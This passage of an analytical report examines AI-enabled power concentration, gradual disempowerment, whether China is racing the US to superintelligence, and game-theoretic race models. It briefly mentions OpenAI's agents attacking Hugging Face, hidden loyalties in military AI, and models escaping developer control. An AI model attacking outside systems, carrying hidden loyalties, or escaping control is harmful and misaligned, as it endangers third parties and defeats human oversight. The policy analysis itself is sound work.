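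These changes would reinforce one another. For example, companies made rich by AI could lobby for fewer limits on it, while AI-made culture could persuade people that handing over decisions was sensible. Kulveit and colleagues think that the process could eventually leave humanity permanently powerless, an existential catastrophe, even if no person or AI intended it.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes on the paper, accepts that most people might lose power this way but doubts that everyone would. Even if wages vanish, someone still owns the companies and the computers. Suppose a worker earns $50,000 in wages and $2,000 from savings, while an investor earns $1 million from capital. If AI eliminates wages and multiplies returns on capital by ten, the worker's income falls to $20,000 and the investor's rises to $10 million. The investor's income goes from about 19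 times the worker's to 500 times, but humans still own all of the money, and a government could tax some of it and share it out.

Defenders of the paper reply that legally owning something is different from controlling it. Britain's tax authority collects money in the King's name, but the King has no say in how the government spends it. Property also exists only as long as the state protects it, and a person with no wages has nothing to fall back on if that protection fails. But the royal example can also support the other side, because English kings gave up their power after a civil war and a revolution, which looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual loss of power.

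The two sides disagree about culture for a similar reason. According to the critical notes, people with money will decide which AI-made culture succeeds, and people whose habits harm them will lose status and influence, so others will not copy them. The other side replies that culture shapes what people want in the first place, and that anonymous social media accounts run by people with very little money can already influence billionaires' views.

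The main disagreement is over whether presidents and the heads of AI companies would lose power too. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* asks how they would, if truthful AI advisers were warning them about it and they were few in number with strong reasons to cooperate. The notes' guess is that the disempowerment of all humans, even with AI that does what people intend, is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

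One reply uses a simple model of two competing groups, A and B, each made up of people and their AI. A's members tell their AI to make the group as powerful as possible. B's members add the condition that they must stay in charge. If that condition weakens B at all, A wins, but A's members may no longer be in control. The model works only if handing over control brings an advantage and the groups can't agree to keep people in charge. A's leaders would also have to give up their own power without noticing or minding, which seems unlikely unless they get bad advice or care more about winning soon than about what happens later.

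Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects instead that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the problem worse, and leave out protest, political conflict and other reactions that could slow or reverse it. People may react to what they expect from AI well before it happens. Polls in which many Americans say they want a pause give his argument some support, although answering a poll is much easier than organising a movement.

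Workers can threaten to strike only while employers need them, so a public that waits to act until AI has replaced most labour will have lost one of its strongest sources of leverage. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests leaving most work on the problem until later, because a slow process gives people time to understand it and use AI to help them respond. Waiting is sensible for research that better AI could do faster, but it is riskier for legal protections, which are easier to win while governments still depend on the people who want them.

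The argument that ordinary people will gradually lose power is therefore much stronger than the argument that humanity as a whole will. The most likely result of gradual disempowerment is that a small group ends up in control, as it would after a coup, but without anyone having to break the law.

### How rivalry between states makes it easier

Rivalry with another country gives leaders respectable reasons to remove the safeguards in the table. The clearest example is secrecy, which makes a company's best model harder for foreign spies to steal but means fewer people know what it can do or who is using it. Outsiders may be the first to notice something wrong, as Hugging Face was when OpenAI's agents attacked it, but outsiders would be much less likely to detect a plot that stayed inside the company.

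Some people who want to beat China call for a single government-run project to build AGI. Pooling US computing power and researchers could speed up the work and make it easier to guard. It would also leave no domestic rival with AI good enough to inspect the project's models or defend against them. The president would control both the project and the military. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, similar pooling leaves a small committee in control of the most powerful AI.

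Emergency powers remove other obstacles. A government that believes it is months from losing a race can shorten the testing of military AI, waive purchasing rules and tell the legislature that the details are secret. These steps might help in a real emergency. But a leader who wanted to seize power would ask for the same things and give the same reasons, so no one could tell from the request alone what he intended.

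A takeover is harder when several developers compete. If no company is far ahead, a court or legislature can use one company's AI to examine another's. An army that buys AI from several suppliers is also less exposed if one supplier's system has a hidden loyalty. However, competition gives every developer a reason to cut corners on safety, and it creates more places from which a dangerous model could leak. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* concludes that neither concentrating AI nor spreading it widely is automatically safe.

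Restricting access to AI to protect the public from misuse can also increase the risks of exclusive access. Anthropic's limits on who can use its models for biology are a reasonable precaution, but if companies restricted every powerful capability in the same way, their leaders would have tools that nobody outside the companies could match.

Davidson and colleagues recommend against centralising AI development in a single project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. People who fear loss of control or a Chinese victory will say that it is necessary, so the recommendation leaves much of the dispute open. Their advice on access is more useful, because it applies even if a government centralises development. Congress, the courts and independent auditors could use the same models as the president and see records of how his staff used them. Each extra user makes a leak more likely, but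 a few hundred vetted people would add much less risk than a public release.

Supporters of an American lead argue that power would be far more concentrated if a one-party state won the race. That is plausible, but it assumes that elections, courts and a law-abiding army would still restrain an American president who controlled the winning AI, and an automated army could weaken those checks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that a country could turn a temporary lead into permanent dominance over others. If the United States did this, the rest of the world would depend on those checks too.

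### Whether the risk is neglected

Reliable counts of the researchers or money devoted to the risk of AI-enabled coups are hard to find, so the claim that this risk is neglected rests on weaker evidence. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 73% of AI researchers thought that a related danger, authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, deserved substantial or extreme concern. But the question brings to mind existing dictatorships more than a coup in a democracy or a plot inside an AI company.

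The new laws on advanced AI deal mainly with other dangers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks, including those from models they use only internally. It defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must also result from one of a few causes, such as help with a weapon of mass destruction or a model escaping its developer's control. A seizure of power with few casualties would probably not meet this definition.

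The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models who sign it to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks to society. These could include a coup, but the code leaves it to developers to identify that risk.

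These omissions matter less because constitutions and criminal law already forbid coups, and the armed forces have long experience of dividing authority. But those protections depend on illegal orders needing people to carry them out, and few laws set out what a military AI must do when it receives such an order.

Anthropic has gone further in the constitution it published in January 2026, which describes how its model Claude should think and behave. The constitution forbids Claude to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate power, even if Anthropic asks. It wants Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that such seizures have traditionally needed. OpenAI also promised in its 2018 charter to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". But the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets its tests for severe risks, tracks only biological and chemical weapons,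 cyberattacks and AI self-improvement.

This evidence suggests that the risk is neglected more in rules and testing than in expert opinion. Anthropic's rule is a start, but the constitution covers only the company's general-access models, not some that it trains for specialised uses. The company can also rewrite the rule. Outsiders would need to check the models that governments and company leaders actually use, since those are the ones that could help with a coup.

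Such a rule also requires an AI to disobey the people in charge of it, which is what researchers who fear loss of control are trying to prevent. The AI could mistake a lawful order for an illegitimate one, or a plotter could convince it that his rivals were staging the coup. Anthropic tries to limit this danger by allowing Claude to refuse openly, like a conscientious objector, but not to deceive or sabotage the people who oversee it.

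## The claim that China is racing the United States to superintelligence

Leaders who want more secrecy, fewer safety rules or a single national AI project often cite China as the reason. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress called for a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. President Trump wrote in September 2026, "We are leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so." If China is not trying to build superintelligence first, the United States may be accepting real dangers to win a race that is partly imaginary.

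The claim that China is racing the United States to superintelligence combines three others:

- Chinese AI companies are close behind American ones.
- China's government is trying to reach superintelligence first.
- Whoever arrives first will win the contest for good.

There is good evidence that Chinese companies are close behind American ones in AI, but much less evidence that the Chinese government is aiming at superintelligence. Whether reaching it first would decide the competition depends on whether a lead in AI can become a decisive strategic advantage, meaning one large enough to dominate all rivals. That question is separate from what China is doing now.

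### How far behind China is

Using its Capabilities Index, Epoch AI found in January 2026 that every model at the frontier since 2023 had been American. Chinese models reached the same level an average of seven months later, with lags ranging from 4 to 14 months. In October 2025 Epoch had estimated that open-weight models lagged by only about three months on average. That figure includes American and European models, though most of the best open models now come from China. AISI estimates the lag on cyber tasks at 4 to 7 months.

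Researchers at leading Chinese labs also say they trail the Americans by months or more, according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026). One of those labs, Z.AI, claimed in August to have matched Anthropic's Mythos at finding security flaws, an ability that had alarmed Beijing earlier in the year. Chen and Gu (2026), in the state-run Global Times article *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*, point to Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), more than any other open model. But a model's size is a poor guide to what it can do.

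Epoch's capability index has been rising by about 14 points a year, so a seven-month lag amounts to a gap of about 8 points (7 ÷ 12 × 14 ≈ 8.2), roughly half the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. If AI began to speed up its own development, a seven-month lag would mean a much larger gap.

These comparisons probably make China look closer than it is, because they cover only models that outsiders can test, and American companies hold back some of their best systems. The prototype behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, for example, was never released. Developers can also tune a model to do well on popular tests, which helps a follower look level with the leader. Even so, a true gap of a year would be small by the standards of most technologies.

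### Chips, export controls and copying

The American lead is much larger in computing power. Epoch estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the AI clusters it tracked, and China about 15%.

Export controls are one reason. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) describes how the United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, then tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips that it could still sell there, and DeepSeek used one of them, the H800, for the models that made it famous. In April 2025 the US government stopped sales of another, the H20, but it later allowed them again and has since allowed sales of the more powerful H200 under certain conditions.

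Rendall and colleagues take this loosening as a sign that the United States is not consistently racing either. A government that believed a few months' lead would decide the future of the world would have little reason to sell its rival better chips. Supporters of the sales reply that selling the chips keeps Chinese companies dependent on American technology.

The controls do seem to hurt China. In *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* ("The stronger AI gets, what do we need more?"), an article in a Communist Party journal, Yang Jianlei (杨, 2026) admits that China still depends on others for high-end training chips. Yang also says that Chinese developers are good at engineering along paths others have opened but weaker at finding new ones, though he argues that outside pressure will push them to find their own. He sees China's strengths as its electricity supply, its complete industrial base and the large number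 of factories where it can try out AI.

Jin and colleagues find some evidence of such a response. Around major American policy announcements, Chinese developers made more copies of open language-model projects to work on. The weekly number of copies per project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States. Chinese research also shifted towards methods that need less computing power. These changes fit what developers short of chips would do, but they do not prove that the controls were the cause, since China was already promoting open-source software before 2022.

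Paul Triolo, a technology analyst, makes a stronger case against the controls in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025). He says they have cost the chip industry hundreds of billions of dollars, provoked China into restricting exports of rare earths, and made cooperation on AI safety much harder. The last point is persuasive, because a government trying to hold back another country's AI industry will struggle to convince that country that a proposal to slow down is sincere. But he gives less weight to the possibility that the gap would be much smaller without the controls.

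American companies say that Chinese developers have also narrowed the gap through distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers. This can be much cheaper than working out how to produce such answers from scratch. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation in early 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot (the maker of Kimi) and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about 150,000 of these, or less than 1%, to DeepSeek. Such counts can show that somebody collected answers on a large scale, but not how much the resulting models improved. Much of the dispute is about the improvement, which outsiders can't check without the companies' training data.

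Blocking one route to a capability may also achieve less than it seems to. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models a rival who can get a capability by several independent routes, such as distillation, theft or its own research, each with a constant chance of success per year. If each of three routes would take three years on average, the rival would wait an average of only one year for the first to succeed (1 ÷ (⅓ + ⅓ + ⅓) = 1). Closing one route lengthens the average wait to 18 months. The extra six months would be valuable if defenders used them well, but the rival could still get the capability by another route.

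If distillation does explain much of China's progress, the race is less close than it looks, and China is less likely to win it. A company can copy only what another has already built, so distillation can help it follow the leaders but not overtake them.

### What Beijing says it wants

The Chinese government's main AI policy, the "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, aims to spread the use of AI through science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government. It calls for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% adoption in key areas by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, and for an "intelligent society" by 2035. China's new five-year plan promises to extend AI Plus. Yang presents AI as a tool for raising productivity rather than a new kind of mind, and says the global contest is moving from model size to practical uses, where China is strong.

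Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026) that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues largely agree. They do not yet see the level of secrecy that marked the nuclear arms race, and they note that much of the lobbying comes from American technology companies, which gain from policies that favour them over foreign rivals.

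Several Chinese companies want to go much further than their government's plans. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said the company's goal is AGI. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as a step towards superintelligence that can improve itself. Z.AI's co-founder told staff in July 2026 that the company would spend two years working on AI that can improve itself and billions of dollars on understanding how AI makes decisions. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) gives the impression that Chinese companies are "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning that they expect human-level AI but take the idea of AI far beyond that level less seriously. Wu's speech is an exception, and a company working on self-improvement could reach superintelligence without planning to.

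In China, company ambitions are hard to separate from state policy, though they are not the same. The Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, said in April 2023 that China should attach importance to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The phrase can mean AGI in the strong sense or merely AI with many uses, so counting how often officials use it is a poor way to tell whether they share Liang's aims.

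Official language about the dangers has become much stronger. In 2025 China's internet regulator warned that AI might make sudden leaps in intelligence, copy itself and compete with humanity for control. In January 2026 the *People's Daily* ran Peng and Zeng's (彭 and 曾) *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the world is watching superintelligence"), a conversation between one of its commentators and an AI safety researcher. After the Hugging Face attack, the website of the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published Zhong Yan's (钟, 2026) *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"). Zhong wrote that more and more people regard loss of control as a real risk, blamed America's market-led approach for the attack, and said the answer was better governance, not a refusal to develop AI.

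According to jacquesthibs, *Qiushi* itself went further in November, warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, an analyst of Chinese AI policy, calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The warning may reflect the journal's own view rather than a change in policy, and the article does not call for a slowdown.

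Such warnings make it harder to argue that Chinese leaders have never considered superintelligence, but they don't show that Beijing is racing towards it. Other officials have more familiar worries. State Security Minister Chen Yixin's long September essay on AI risks never mentions human extinction, as Thorbecke points out in *AI Armageddon looks different from China*. NDTV Profit's *China Spy Chief Warns Of AI Risks As Anthropic CEO Urges Brakes* reports that his greatest concern was "hostile forces" using AI to spread rumours and threaten the political system. Beijing has not adopted Washington's vocabulary either. When asked why the American account of September's summit used the term "super intelligence", a spokesperson said only that China respects the US choice of term, according to People's Daily's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026).

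### Why others think the race is real

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that a Chinese lead in AI would "pose grave danger" to the world, and that the United States should keep its export controls even while it slows down. Anthropic competes with Chinese companies and is preparing to go public, so it has an interest in the controls. Amodei has also changed his mind. In 2017 he warned that a race between the two countries could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen". Neither fact shows that he is wrong now, and there are several good arguments that the race is real.

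A government can compete for a technology without sharing Silicon Valley's view of where it leads. Mint reports that a senior Chinese official has called AI the main battleground of the country's rivalry with the United States, and that Beijing pressed companies to match the American model Mythos as soon as it saw what Mythos could do. If Beijing reacted the same way to each new American model, China would keep moving towards superintelligence even without a plan to build it.

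Another argument is that public documents are weak evidence about secret programmes, because a state that intended to reach superintelligence first would gain little by announcing it. Intentions can also change faster than capabilities. China has good engineers, plenty of electricity and models only months behind American ones, so it could turn a policy of adoption into a crash programme quite quickly, although its shortage of chips would limit the effort. American officials have reason to plan for that possibility.

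Beijing has also shown no wish to slow down. Its foreign ministry dismissed American calls for restraint as "fearmongering". Vesti.bg's *Двойният страх на Китай от изкуствения интелект* (2026), a Bulgarian article that draws on Newsweek, reports that the Global Times saw a "hidden agenda" in Amodei's proposal because it would shut China out of American hardware and expertise. The complaint is understandable, since a country that is behind has little reason to accept a general slowdown while the leader also tries to deny it the means to compete.

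These arguments show that China is competing hard and would respond to an American breakthrough, but not that its government is now giving up safety to reach superintelligence first, as a race in the strict sense would require. On the public evidence, that part of the claim is overblown, though Washington could help make it true by acting as if it already were. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao, writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing, fears that the language of a race makes each side read even the other's precautions as hostile moves. She adds that a malfunctioning AI system could look like a deliberate attack. Chinese scholars have their own reasons to play down the contest, because doing so weakens the case for export controls, but the United States has wrongly assumed it was in a race before.

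### The missile gap, 1957–1961

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. Many Americans concluded that the Soviets would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. US intelligence agencies produced a series of estimates:

| Estimate made in | For | Soviet ICBMs estimated | Actual number |
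|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Mid-1958 to mid-1959 | Up to 10 | None ready for use |
| August 1958 | 1960 | 100 | A handful at most |
| August 1958 | 1961, or 1962 at the latest | 500 | About 4 in 1961 |
| February 1960 | Mid-1961 | 140–200 | About 4 |
| September 1961 | The time of writing | 10–25 | About 4 |

The 1958 figure of 500 was more than a hundred times too high for 1961. Analysts had few photographs of Soviet launch sites, so they estimated how many missiles Soviet industry could build and then had to guess how many it would build. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, made their guess worse by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. In fact, the first Soviet ICBM was huge and impractical, and he had decided to deploy very few while his engineers worked on better ones.

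The mistaken belief in a missile gap also suited people in Washington. The Air Force wanted more missiles, manufacturers wanted to sell them, and John F. Kennedy used the supposed gap against the Republicans in the 1960 presidential campaign. Rendall and colleagues liken today's technology lobbying to past cases in which groups with privileged information and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat.

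By September 1961, satellite photographs had largely settled that the United States was ahead of the Soviet Union in missiles. Kennedy's defence secretary had told reporters as early as February that there was no sign of a Soviet lead, yet the administration still accelerated its missile programmes that spring. The United States had more than 1,000 ICBMs by 1967. The Soviet Union, now well behind and humiliated in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, began a huge build-up and overtook the American total by about 1970. The mistaken belief in a Soviet lead had helped to produce the American lead, which then gave the Soviets a reason to catch up. That belief was not the only cause of the build-ups, because the United States had begun developing its main new missile under President Eisenhower and both countries' armed forces would have wanted large arsenals anyway.

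The parallel with AI is closest in how people judge a rival's intentions. American analysts in 1958 knew roughly what the Soviet Union could build and assumed that it would build it. People who conclude from China's engineers and electricity that it is racing to superintelligence are reasoning in a similar way.

The comparison with the missile gap is much weaker on capabilities. Anyone can download Kimi K3 and test it, so estimates of the gap in AI are very unlikely to be wrong by a factor of a hundred. But satellites cannot photograph a government's intentions or a better algorithm, so evidence may never settle the argument as it did in September 1961. Correcting a mistake about the race would also do less good, because AI companies would go on competing for customers even if both governments lost interest, whereas only governments buy ICBMs. And unlike a missile in its silo, an AI system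 that a company has built too hastily could cause a disaster without anyone deciding to use it as a weapon.

### States that buy, host or build AI

No other country has companies that match the leading American and Chinese ones, but several control something both sides need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of those chips. Triolo says the American controls dragged the Netherlands and Japan into the contest. Taiwan is in the most danger. Triolo fears that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might move against the island to cut off their supply of chips.

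The European Union has the most ambitious AI rules and is trying to catch up in computing power. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for up to five very large computing centres. Europe's best-known developer, France's Mistral, is much smaller than its American rivals. The EU's influence therefore comes mostly from its market, since American and Chinese companies must follow its rules to sell there.

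Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company. The British government's most distinctive contribution is AISI, which tests other countries' models. Its tests give British officials unusually good information about the risks, although they can't order an American company to stop.

The Gulf states have money, energy and land. The United Arab Emirates is building a 5-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with American partners. In November 2025 the US government approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips to each of two companies, one Emirati and one Saudi. Hosting this computing power gives the Gulf governments some leverage, but they still depend on American export licences to get the chips.

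India has a very large number of users and engineers but relatively little computing power. Its national AI programme, approved in 2024, has a budget of about $1.2 billion over five years, much of it for chips that local companies and researchers can rent cheaply. India hosted the international AI summit in February 2026.

Smaller countries mostly have to choose whose models to build on. In November 2025 Singapore's national programme for Southeast Asian languages released a version based on Alibaba's Qwen, after earlier ones had used Meta's Llama. Switzerland has trained its own fully open model, Apertus, but it is far less capable than the leading models. A free Chinese model that a government can run on its own machines is attractive if that government can't afford to train its own model and doesn't want to depend on an American company's servers. Chinese policy openly encourages such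 releases, and China is plainly trying to win this contest for users.

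## The "Racing to the Precipice" model and its successors

Even if China is not racing to superintelligence, AI companies already compete with foreign rivals and with each other, and competition can make them all less careful than they would like to be. A developer that tests a model for another three months gives up some speed, money or performance, a loss known as the safety tax. Without rivals, it would accept that loss whenever the extra safety was worth the wait. But if a rival is two months behind, the developer might lose its lead by waiting, and the rival might then release something more dangerous. If the developer cuts its precautions to stay ahead, the rival has a reason to cut its own.

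Researchers use game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, to work out how far this process would go. They usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. Their models help identify what makes a race dangerous, and what a person has to assume to conclude that racing or pausing is rational. Researchers can't use them to estimate the real chance of a disaster, because nobody knows the right numbers to put in.

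### Capability minus safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the model that many later ones extend or dispute. The paper began as a technical report at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and appeared in the journal *AI & Society* in 2016.

"Racing to the Precipice" models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins. The chance of avoiding disaster equals the winner's safety level, regardless of the losers' precautions, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.8 has a 20% chance of causing a disaster.

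A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When enmity is 0, the team doesn't care who builds the AI, and when it is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The lead, Δ, is the difference in capability between the top two teams. It has the same units as safety, so a team with a lead of 0.3 could choose a safety level of 0.3 and still tie with a rival that took no precautions.

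### Why the leader's safety depends on its lead

Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability. The leader would like to be completely safe, since it benefits from winning only if there is no disaster. But if it is too careful, the runner-up can overtake it by taking fewer precautions. To draw level, the runner-up has to choose a safety level of *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's. It therefore compares two expected values:

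- Overtake the leader: *s* − Δ
- Let the leader win: (1 − *e*)*s*

The leader keeps its place if the runner-up does at least as well by letting it win:

- (1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − Δ
- *es* ≤ Δ
- *s* ≤ Δ/*e*

The leader picks the highest safety level at which it still wins, which is its lead divided by enmity, or 1 if that fraction is greater than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same answer but leave out the algebra. With a lead of 0.3, the results are:

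| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster | Runner-up's expected value either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 70% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% | 0.3 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0% | 0.7 |

Each team's capability is the same in every row. The danger disappears only because the runner-up cares less about losing and so takes less risk to win.

When enmity is below 1, the model also has more dangerous equilibria, in which the runner-up cuts its safety further than it needs to and the leader has to cut its own in response. Both teams do worse in these, so Δ/*e* is the more natural prediction.

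If the teams are exactly level, their lead is zero, so under the formula the winner takes no precautions and disaster is certain, however slight their enmity. This happens because the smallest advantage decides the race in the model. In reality luck also matters, so later models give each side only a probability of winning.

### More teams and more information

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous because the top two are likely to be closer together. If the capabilities of *n* teams are spread at random between 0 and a maximum, the average lead is that maximum divided by *n* + 1. The maximum also measures how much capability matters compared with skimping on safety, so a team gains little by skimping when the maximum is high.

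Armstrong and colleagues compared races in which teams know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | Maximum capability | Teams | Know nobody's | Know only their own | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

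In the "Racing to the Precipice" model, the race is always safest when teams don't know where they stand. Cutting precautions then raises a team's chance of winning only slightly, and the team bears the extra risk even in races it would have won anyway. When two teams know they are close, however, a small cut can decide the race.

It is less clear whether teams should know only their own capability or everyone's. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak. With full information, the leader takes risks if it has a close rival. When enmity is low, as in the bottom two rows, full information can be safer.

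Adding teams can even reduce the risk of disaster when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. With an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because a weak and therefore reckless team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

The resulting advice is to build trust between teams, merge some of them and favour research in which cutting corners brings little advantage. Merging is also risky, because a single project would concentrate power.

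A contract can also lower enmity without making the teams like each other any better. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds one under which the winner gives part of a very large profit to good causes. Suppose that enmity is 1, that the winner gives away half the prize and that a rival dislikes the chosen causes only 40% as much as a disaster. Effective enmity falls to 0.625 (0.5 ÷ 0.8), and a team leading by 0.3 raises its safety from 0.3 to 0.48. Companies gain most from signing when the race is most dangerous. However, a winner powerful enough to disrupt the courts could refuse to pay.

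### When a worse disaster does not deter anyone

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that competing companies or governments would not hold back, however bad the possible disaster, because both sides would suffer it whoever caused it.

The argument is easiest to follow with invented numbers. Two countries can each deploy an AI that costs 10 to build and has an 80% chance of being safe. A disaster would cost each country 100. The country that deploys first gets the whole value of a safe AI, *V*, and the other gets nothing:

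- Deploy first: 0.8*V* − (0.2 × 100) − 10 = 0.8*V* − 30
- Let the rival deploy: −(0.2 × 100) = −20

Deploying is better than letting the rival do it if *V* is above 12.5. But a country expects to come out ahead only if *V* is above 37.5. Between these values both would rush to deploy an AI that they expect to leave them worse off than if nobody had built it. Tan calls this the "suicide region". If the disaster cost 1,000 instead of 100, the region would stretch from 12.5 to 262.5. The lower limit stays the same because the expected cost of disaster appears in both payoffs and cancels out. (Tan's proof that the region widens subtracts the limits in the wrong order, but the conclusion is right.)

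A country that trusts itself more than its rival has an even stronger reason to hurry. Suppose it thinks its own AI is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 70%. If a disaster counts as a loss of 100, going first reduces its expected loss by 10, which covers the whole cost of building the AI. The worse it thinks a disaster would be, the more it gains by going first. Tan points out that the heads of several AI companies have used this reasoning to justify competing.

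The cancellation assumes that if one side waits, the other deploys anyway, with the same chance of disaster. If waiting persuaded the rival to wait too, or gave either side time to make its AI safer, the size of the disaster would matter again. Tan defends the assumption by saying that the model describes the end of a race already under way. Abraham, Kavner and Moon of RAND instead study the choice between cooperating and racing before the race begins, and find that restraint can be stable if the harm from losing control exceeds the advantage of going first. The suicide region is therefore a useful warning about the last weeks before deployment, but it gives little reason to think that restraint is hopeless years earlier.

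Tan also expects that a smaller disaster, or "warning shot", would not stop the race because the prize would be as large as before. The companies' pauses after the Hugging Face attack are some evidence against this, though they were brief and covered only part of the companies' work.

Tan proposes two remedies that change the payoffs. One is to make whoever deploys first put down a deposit in advance and forfeit it if independent experts have not certified the AI as safe. The deposit would have to be twice one side's loss from the disaster to remove the suicide region completely, and Tan admits nobody could pay that when the disaster is global ruin. The other remedy is to share the prize. In the example above, guaranteeing the loser 40% of the AI's value would be enough.

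### How bad the danger must look before states pause

Roussel and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion with a model in which each of two states either races, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses for long enough to make its AI safe. Each side has only a probability of winning, which depends on the gap in capability and on how uncertain the technology is. The result can fall into one of four "worlds":

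- **Preemption:** both states race.
- **Trust:** both prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but each will race if it expects the other to.
- **Safe Harmony:** both pause.
- **Subversion:** the leader pauses and the state behind it keeps racing.

Which world the states are in depends mainly on how bad they think losing control of superintelligence would be, compared with how good it would be to win safely. For states that are exactly level, the formulas give these thresholds, as multiples of the value of a safe win:

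| Conditions | A joint pause becomes stable above | Each pauses even if the other races above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller advantage for the winner, little uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the top row, states will race if they think a loss of control would be only as bad as winning is good. If they think it would be five times as bad, they can agree to pause, but each has to trust the other. If they think it would be ten times as bad, neither needs an agreement to pause. More uncertainty about the technology lowers both thresholds because cutting corners is less certain to bring victory.

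A lead doesn't make both sides safer. Suppose one state would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice. Under the conditions in the top row, that state pauses whatever its rival does once it considers a loss of control 1.4 times as bad as winning is good. The state behind keeps racing against a paused leader until it considers a loss of control 3.6 times as bad as winning is good, because cutting corners is its only real chance of winning.

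Emery-Xu, Park and Trager had already studied safety in races where rivals differ in capability and have incomplete information about each other (*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, 2024). Roussel and colleagues cite that paper and the original model for the claims that states are most tempted to cut corners when they are nearly level, and less tempted when winning brings a smaller advantage.

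Most people would consider extinction far more than nine times as bad as winning is good, so the model might seem to predict that governments would already have paused. They haven't, which suggests that their leaders put the risk well below 15% or don't think in these terms. Roussel and colleagues argue that perceptions are shifting, and point to expert statements, opinion polls and the government safety institutes founded since 2023. But a government gives up far less by founding an institute than by pausing, so the institutes are weak evidence that governments would give up a chance at superintelligence.

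### Racing and pacing when rivals can respond

In all the models discussed so far, each side decides once. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (September 2026), Fudenberg and Koh let two companies change speed at any time and react to each other. They ask when self-interest alone would lead the companies to pace AI, that is, to develop it more slowly than is technically possible so that safety work can keep up.

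In this model, safety work advances at a fixed speed, slower than the fastest speed at which companies can improve their AI. There is no risk while the best AI stays at or below the level that safety work can handle. Above that level, there is some chance per unit of time (the hazard) that a disaster permanently ends both companies' profits. A company earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does.

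One of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples shows how this works. Safety advances at half the maximum speed, a company's profit grows at a rate of 2 for each unit of progress it makes, and it shrinks at a rate of 1 for each unit its rival makes. There are then two thresholds for the hazard:

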